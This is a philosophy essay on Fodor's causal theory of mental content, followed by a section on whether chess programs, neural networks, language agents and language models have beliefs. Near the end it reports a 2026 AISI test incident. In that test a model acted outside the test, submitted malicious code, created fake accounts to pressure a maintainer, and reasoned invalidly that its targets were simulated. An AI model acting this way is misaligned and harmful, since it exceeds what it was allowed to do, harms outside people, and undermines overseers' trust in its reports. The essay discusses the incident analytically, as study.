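Jones and colleagues imagine that Disney's special-effects staff disguise a donkey so well that a man called Jones takes it for a horse even after a careful look. Because he is mistaken, the donkey's power to cause "horse" should depend asymmetrically on the power of horses to do so. Horses should therefore still cause "horse" in Jones if disguised donkeys did not. But disguised donkeys look just like horses, so if they did not cause "horse" in him, the most likely reason would be that something had gone badly wrong with his eyes or brain, and then horses would not cause it either. The dependence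 is therefore not asymmetric, and the theory implies that Jones's symbol means *horse or Disney donkey*. The objection is serious because the theory was designed to explain mistakes, and people usually mistake one thing for another because the two look alike.

Dennett raises the same difficulty about Twin Earth. If some XYZ reached Earth and caused Fodor's "water" symbol, it would do so because it looks and tastes like water, and we could not remove its power to cause the symbol without also removing H₂O's. "Water" would then mean *H₂O or XYZ*. By the same reasoning, it would mean this for Fodor's double too, so their thoughts would have the same ordinary content. But chapter 2 starts by assuming that their contents differ, so Fodor's theory of meaning seems to contradict the example that led him to narrow content.

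Jones and colleagues give a different kind of counterexample, set on an island whose people believe in many gods. A working proton detector washes ashore from a shipwreck. It has a red light that goes on whenever a proton hits the detector. The chief priest decrees that the light shows the presence of the god Jaf, and from then on the islanders think "Jaf" whenever they see the light. A mechanism in their heads now reliably connects "Jaf" with protons, which seems to be all that Fodor requires for the symbol to mean *proton*.

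Fodor may be able to answer this version of the story with his second condition. The islanders already recognized other signs of Jaf, and those signs would go on causing "Jaf" whether or not protons did. But we can change the story so that the priest invents Jaf on the day the detector arrives and the red light is the god's only sign. Fodor could then insist that the islanders have the concept of a proton and very strange beliefs about protons. Jones and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether a theory of content was right if he did, since philosophers test such theories against our judgments about what people mean, and those judgments take people's other beliefs into account.

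In *Jerry A. Fodor, Psychosemantics*, Callaway (1990) argues that the theory also cannot distinguish two thoughts about the same thing. Rain is precipitation of liquid H₂O from the atmosphere, so whatever rain causes, such precipitation causes too. Yet a community could understand "rain" without having the idea of precipitation or H₂O. To find out which of the two its members mean, we would have to look at what else they believe about rain, as a holist would recommend.

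### The revision of 1990

Fodor revised the theory in *A Theory of Content* (1990). He now stressed what he called the robustness of meaning, which is that "cow" tokens still mean *cow* even though all sorts of things cause them. He also preferred to state the dependence as a relation between laws. The law that cats cause "cow" depends on the law that cows do, but not vice versa. He disliked explaining laws by counterfactuals but used counterfactuals anyway, for want of anything better. In counterfactual terms, some possible world in which cows cause "cow" and other things do not must be more like the actual world than any in which other things cause "cow" and cows do not.

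He used this comparison of worlds to answer the XYZ objection when he replied to a 1988 talk by Paul Boghossian. For only H₂O to cause "water", people would have to be able to tell H₂O from XYZ, perhaps with better instruments. For only XYZ to cause "water", they would need that ability too, and their disposition to apply "water" only to the same kind of stuff as their local samples would also have to change. This extra change makes the second world further away, so "water" means *H₂O*.

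Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content* (1991), replies that the two worlds may not need equal changes in our powers of detection. Suppose a slight change to our nasal tissue would make XYZ smell foul, while H₂O remained very hard to identify with certainty. It might then take less physical change to reach the world in which only XYZ causes "water", even counting the change in our dispositions. If Fodor insisted that a change in what we intend by "water" counts for more than a change in our noses, he would be using facts about intentions to measure the distance between worlds, and the theory was supposed to do without such facts.

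Fodor also added a condition about actual history, under which "water" means *H₂O* only if H₂O has actually caused some tokens of "water". This excludes XYZ if nobody on Earth has ever encountered it. It would also exclude a disguised donkey that Jones never sees, but not one that has already fooled him.

Boghossian thinks the condition has unacceptable consequences. Unicorns have never caused anything, so nobody could have a simple symbol for them, and "unicorn" would have to be a compound of other symbols. The condition also leaves the underlying problem unsolved. Suppose our lakes contain traces of a third substance, ABC, which differs from H₂O only in ways that would show up inside a black hole, where no human could survive to observe them. ABC has caused a few "water" tokens, and we could never tell it from H₂O, so the theory implies that "water" covers both. Most of us would say that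 ABC is an impurity in water, much as iron pyrites is an impurity in a sample of gold. It seems, then, that a word can apply to one substance and not another even if we could never tell them apart.

Another difficulty is that cows cause "cow" only by producing some pattern in our eyes or ears, and the same pattern would cause "cow" without a cow. The theory must therefore explain why "cow" doesn't mean the pattern. Fodor answered that, given suitable background beliefs, almost any glimpse or whiff can make someone think of a cow, so there is no definite list of patterns for the symbol to mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this only changes the problem. If cows came to look, sound and smell different, they might stop causing "cow" while each of the old patterns could still cause it. The patterns would then not depend on cows in the way the theory requires, and there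 would be no single law on which all the others depend.

### Putnam on causes and counterfactuals

Hilary Putnam discussed the revised theory in a lecture called *A Theory of Reference*. In one everyday example, both soldiers and people who pretend to be soldiers cause us to say "soldier". Under the theory, the word means *soldier* only if soldiers could still cause us to say it when pretenders did not. But as long as "soldier" means *soldier*, we should expect pretenders to cause people to say it too. The nearest possible world in which they do not is probably one in which the word means something else, and there real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. A world in which everyone can always spot an impostor is much further from ours.

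Putnam also imagines that somebody coins "superbillionaire" for a person worth at least a hundred billion dollars. Half a dozen people qualify, but they hide their wealth and never use the word, so no superbillionaire ever causes anyone to say it. It refers to them all the same. Fodor could reply that his theory is not meant for words that have definitions. According to Putnam, though, we can find out which words have definitions only by interpreting the language, and Fodor wanted to settle what each word refers to without doing that first. (Fodor might confine the theory to the inner code, but Putnam thought this would interest only people who accept that all our concepts are innate.)

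His more basic objection is to Fodor's use of "cause". If a man with high blood pressure ignores his doctor's advice about food and exercise and has a heart attack, we may blame his habits or his blood pressure, depending on what we want to know. Suppose Fodor tries to avoid this dependence on our interests by counting everything that contributes to an effect as a cause. Then the past behavior of English speakers is a cause of our saying "cat". If earlier speakers had not used the word, cats would not make us say it now. But if cats did not make us say it, because it meant something else, earlier speakers would still have contributed to our saying it. The effect of cats on our use of the word therefore depends asymmetrically on the effect of earlier speakers, so on Fodor's theory "cat" would refer to the past behavior of English speakers.

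Fodor needs the everyday notion of a cause, which picks out some contributing factors and leaves the rest in the background. Putnam thinks this notion depends on people's interests, and being interested in something already requires being able to think about it. Fodor could answer that geologists use the same notion and nobody thinks rocks depend on our interests. Putnam agrees that geologists are entitled to it, but concludes that even geology relies on a human point of view. If he is right, Fodor has not reduced meaning to something independent of that point of view. But the argument would give eliminativism little support, because beliefs would be no worse off than rivers and rocks.

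### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

Several critics in the 1990s asked why the dependence should exist. A token of "horse" in the brain is presumably some pattern of firing neurons. Many things should be able to produce such a pattern, and it would be odd if cows could do so only because horses can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Fodor can't use the obvious explanation, that the pattern means *horse* and we sometimes mistake cows for horses, because it assumes the meaning that the dependence is supposed to explain. The encyclopedia also cites Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who noted that a well-placed electrode could presumably trigger the neurons directly, whether or not horses could. If so, almost no symbol in a real brain meets Fodor's second condition.

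Fodor could reply, as he did about protons, that the dependence only has to exist, whatever mechanism produces it. That would keep the theory free of circular definitions. But our confidence that cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do seems to come from already knowing what "horse" means. If we set that knowledge aside and consider only neurons and their causes, we have little reason to expect the pattern Fodor describes. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because better examples or a further condition would not answer it.

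### What became of the theory

Fodor kept the causal approach. By *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he no longer relied on narrow content and took content to be just a relation between brain and world. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, think this raised the new problem of whether computations inside the head could keep track of content that lies partly outside it. Fodor combined the causal approach with the claim that most concepts expressed by single words have no internal structure, a position that Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, calls informational atomism.

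Few philosophers now think asymmetric dependence succeeds, but no rival has won general acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still don't agree on how to separate the causes that fix a symbol's meaning from the rest, and attempts to do so repeatedly risk tacitly assuming the meaning they are supposed to explain. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* started a long online discussion after he heard that philosophers at Rutgers, Fodor's university, took it for granted that psychosemantics had failed. Frances Egan, who teaches there, replied that no available theory can distinguish a thought about cows from one about undetached parts of cows, and that minor changes would not help. Eric Thomson answered that neuroscientists routinely measure how much information brain cells carry about the world, so the causal theorists had found something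 necessary for content, even if it was not sufficient.

Fodor feared that if nobody could explain meaning in other terms, we would have to conclude that nothing has meaning. Stich and Laurence's *Intentionality and Naturalism* (1994) argues that this does not follow, at least if explaining meaning requires a definition. Nobody has managed to define "pig" either, and that is no reason to conclude that there are no pigs. Fodor himself had long insisted that almost no words have definitions. Boghossian likewise sees no obvious reason why a property must be among the basic properties physicists list, or depend on them, to be real. If they are right, the failure of asymmetric dependence does not show that beliefs lack content, though it leaves Fodor without an account of how symbols get theirs.

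## Beliefs and goals in machines, from a chess program to language models

### The queen that comes out early

The chess program example comes from an objection of Dennett's. The designer of a rival program had told him that the program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early." Dennett saw no reason to expect a closer match between people's beliefs and the processes in their brains. His objection threatens RTM, which seems to require a representation with that meaning.

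Fodor grants that a machine need not represent any of its rules, including any more detailed ones that produce the habit. For any machine that follows written instructions, another could compute the same thing with the steps wired in. Some rules have to be wired in, because a computer whose rules were all merely written down would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard with the rules chalked on it.

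The machine must represent whatever its computations operate on. The chess program chooses moves by computing over actual and possible positions, so it needs explicit representations of the board. It would need an explicit rule about the queen only if consulting that rule were a step in the computation, and Fodor thinks it isn't one in Dennett's example. His motto is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", meaning that if a thought is an episode in a mental process, some symbol has to carry its content. Complying with a rule is no evidence of representing it, since the planets comply with Kepler's law without thinking about it.

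We can predict a machine's behavior by attributing a goal to it, even if the machine does not represent that goal. Suppose a chess program scores each position by how many squares its pieces attack. It will tend to bring its queen out early, because a queen in the open attacks many squares. Someone who thinks the program wants its queen out will predict most games correctly, but will go wrong in openings where moving another piece would let the program attack more squares. A program with an explicit instruction to bring its queen out early would do so even then. To tell the two programs apart, we would have to test them in unusual positions or read their code.

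Fodor says in a note that, like Dennett, he is only assuming for the sake of argument that the program really thinks, and that they could have had the same discussion about people.

### A network with no separate beliefs

A programmer can point to the part of a chess program's memory that holds the position. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or "weights", and many such networks seem to have no separate part that holds a particular piece of information. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argue that if human memory works like some of these networks, there are no beliefs. Bermúdez reprints their paper together with Fodor's chapter.

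Their argument starts from the common-sense view that beliefs are separate items. Inspector Clouseau recalls the butler saying that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which of these beliefs he relied on.

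Ramsey and his colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true, though they had left that sentence out of the training. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

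In a conventional database, the extra fact would be one extra entry. The two networks instead had different weights throughout, and no particular difference corresponded to the fact about fish. Because each weight helps store many facts and each answer depends on many weights, the three philosophers concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur contributed to a given answer. They also argued that the many possible networks that store this fact have nothing in common that a network theorist could describe, a point they credit to Fodor. They expected him to agree with their conditional claim and treat it as a reason to reject such models of memory.

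One reply is that the network may store its facts separately, in a form that nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and his colleagues conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that one was likely.

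### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

This problem does not arise in the same form for language agents, which are programs that combine a language model (a large neural network trained to predict text) with memories, goals and plans written in ordinary sentences. Their designers store each memory separately, so a programmer can delete one without changing the others.

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply Fodor's three conditions to agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. These agents live in a simulated town called Smallville, which they observe and act in through written descriptions. Each starts with a backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The program adds everything the agent observes to a list of sentences called a memory stream. A language model rates these memories for importance, selects the relevant ones, draws general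 conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident of Smallville, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions to plan the party. Without the goal, an observer would find little to connect these conversations.

Fodor's first condition is that beliefs can be true or false and desires satisfied or frustrated. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the stored sentences clearly meet this condition, since they are written in English.

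The second condition is that the states have causal powers. The sentence about the party went into the planning step and shaped what the agent did next. Unlike Dennett's chess program, this agent has a written goal that its program uses. But between receiving the goal and producing a plan, the language model does a great deal of computation that isn't written out in English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that these agents' language of thought "is English" therefore describes what the agents store better than how they get from one stored sentence to the next. That step takes place inside a neural network, so the 1990 argument still applies to it.

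The third condition is that the generalizations of commonsense psychology are largely true of the states. The agent wanted a party, and it did what someone who wanted a party would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out one reason for this: designers make the stored sentences work the way common sense says beliefs and desires work. Fodor's condition doesn't depend on how the generalizations came to be true, so the agent can still meet it. But commonsense psychology's success in predicting the agent is less surprising than its success in predicting people, whom nobody designed to fit the theory.

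Other theories of belief have different conditions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a full-fledged believer must also be disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be a borderline case at best. Some functionalists define belief by its role in the best scientific theory of human minds, which may exclude a system built so differently from humans. Fodor's conditions include neither consciousness nor human biology.

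### Whose meaning is it?

The sentences in an AI agent's memory mean something to English speakers, but that does not show that the agent has beliefs, since a shopping list also means something to them and has none. Fodor's account of belief requires inner symbols whose content does not depend on anyone reading them.

Fodor's own theory, on which a symbol's content depends on what would cause it, gives an odd result in Smallville. Suppose the program writes "the stove is on" into the memory of any nearby agent whenever a simulated stove is on. A record in the simulation reliably causes the sentence, so the theory seems to imply that the sentence is about that record, even though we read it as being about a stove.

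A language model that handles only text raises a more general version of the problem. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated it in 2020 with a very intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages, though it has never seen anything on land. Bender and Koller argue that when one islander describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus will not understand what a catapult is.

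Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's internal states. They add that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They also note that some models now process images too, so an argument from lack of perception would not cover them.

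The causal chain from cats to a language model may not be enough for Fodor. Once training has fixed the model's weights, the word "cat" would have the same effect on it even if there were no more cats. Fodor requires that a symbol's other causes depend on the cause that gives it its meaning, a condition he calls asymmetric dependence. This might imply that the model's internal state means the word and not the animal. However, the word would also still make people think of cats, so the example may count against Fodor's theory as much as against the claim that the model's state means cats.

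A model's words could refer to things even if its internal states did not. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who recites French sentences without knowing French. The person has beliefs, but whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them is a separate question. They report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think a model's words may be meaningful because the model belongs to our linguistic community, whatever its psychology. On that view, a model could refer to Paris without having any beliefs about it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold that some kinds of output could be meaningful only if the model were a genuine speaker.

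### Looking for facts inside a language model

Without an agent's memory file, evidence for beliefs has to come from the network itself. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. It learned to give high probability to legal moves. They trained a "probe", a second program that reads the model's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time. The model did equally well on games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, although the researchers had left all such games out of its training.

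A probe might recover the board from traces of past moves even if the model itself never uses them that way. The researchers therefore altered the activity that seemed to represent a square, for instance changing a black piece to a white one. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the predicted moves were illegal on the real one. This bears on Fodor's second condition, since the state that carries information about the board also affects what the model does. It is also close to what Fodor required of a chess machine, though a pattern of activity that tracks a square need not have the grammar of an inner sentence.

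An experiment on GPT-J, a larger language model, comes closer to everyday belief. Meng and colleagues (2022) gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They disrupted the activity produced by the tower's name until the model stopped giving this answer, then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. Certain activity in a middle layer had a large effect. They could then adjust that layer so that the model placed the tower in Rome and also produced advice to fly to Rome to see it.

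This looks like the hidden code that Ramsey and his colleagues had challenged their critics to find, since when the researchers changed one fact, related answers changed too. But Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the edit is fragile. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could normally draw that conclusion, so the edited state does badly on Fodor's third condition. It may be closer to a tendency to follow one phrase with another.

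Finding a concept is also not enough to show what a system believes or wants. Chalmers observes that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on this problem by using separate probes to find names, countries and which name goes with which country. Together the probes could recover a whole proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

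Knowing which proposition a system represents does not settle whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is merely supposing it. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", which would list a system's attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 percent confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. A log of Dennett's program would presumably contain no entry about getting the queen out early. Nobody has a general method for producing such logs, and existing work concentrates on knowledge and belief. The Othello and Eiffel Tower experiments therefore provide evidence about how models represent facts but little about whether they represent goals.

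Chalmers calls the theory such a log would need "psychosemantics", after Fodor's book. He thinks this theory will probably have to consider both the causes and the effects of an internal state, because looking at causes works well for perception but poorly for abstract ideas such as democracy.

The evidence that models have beliefs is also incomplete. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether a model must also mark some claims internally as true and others as false, and use these marks to decide what to write. Some researchers reported finding such a distinction, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that those studies were flawed. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they defend an account of belief based on internal representations, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models meet it.

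### When answers and actions come apart

Slight changes in the wording of a question can make a language model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires, because a believer should behave consistently.

They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one plays chess to win while another writes poetry and has no interest in chess. Belief-desire explanation would then still work within a conversation, but the beliefs would be very short-lived, whereas most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. Alternatively, a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. Its answers would then be a poor guide to its beliefs, and researchers would have to look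 for the beliefs in its internal states or actions.

An incident in July 2026 shows why the difference between answers and actions matters. In a test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

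In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. They found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

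According to commonsense psychology, someone who wants to avoid harming people and believes that an attack would harm them will not attack, all else being equal. The model may have wanted the data more, just as Hamlet's wish to see Claudius damned outweighed his wish to kill him at prayer. It may have believed during the attack that the target was simulated, whatever it said when asked. Or its answers and its actions may have come from different processes, with no single belief behind both. Only the first two explanations keep belief-desire psychology. The investigators also used the language of belief. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes AISI's earlier statement that it was unsure to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

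### The intentional stance and the skeptic

Dennett's approach makes much of the search for inner symbols unnecessary. List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) adapts the approach to AI by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. He thinks a system made of mindless parts can still qualify, since people are made of mindless cells. Dennett's own version counts as an agent anything whose behavior we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and List expects many people to find that this makes agency depend too much on the observer.

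Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that Dennett counts a system as a believer only if talk of beliefs and desires explains it better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device, which excludes thermometers. The Smallville agent plausibly meets this requirement, because the goal of holding a party connects a long series of conversations. Taking Dennett's stance doesn't require us to believe what a system says about itself. In the AISI test, someone who assumed that the model cared most about getting the data could have predicted attacks that its answers about harm gave no reason to expect.

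A skeptic can accept these predictions and still doubt that the models have beliefs. Language models learn from human writing, much of which describes people acting on what they believe and want. A system that continued such writing accurately would seem to act on beliefs and desires whether or not it had any. Imitation is therefore an obvious rival explanation for our success in predicting language models, whereas Fodor could argue that only beliefs and desires explain our success in predicting people. Bender and colleagues made a related criticism in 2021, calling these models "stochastic parrots" that reproduce statistical patterns in text without understanding it.

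Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text, and the Othello model did come to represent a board that nobody had described to it. This is a good answer to the claim that models contain only patterns of words, but it is less effective against a skeptic who grants that models represent things and denies that these representations function as beliefs and desires. An experiment based on Fodor's requirement that one state have both the content and the causal power could help settle the matter. Researchers would look for a state in the model that represents the attack as harmful to real people, alter it, and see whether the model's answers and its actions both change.
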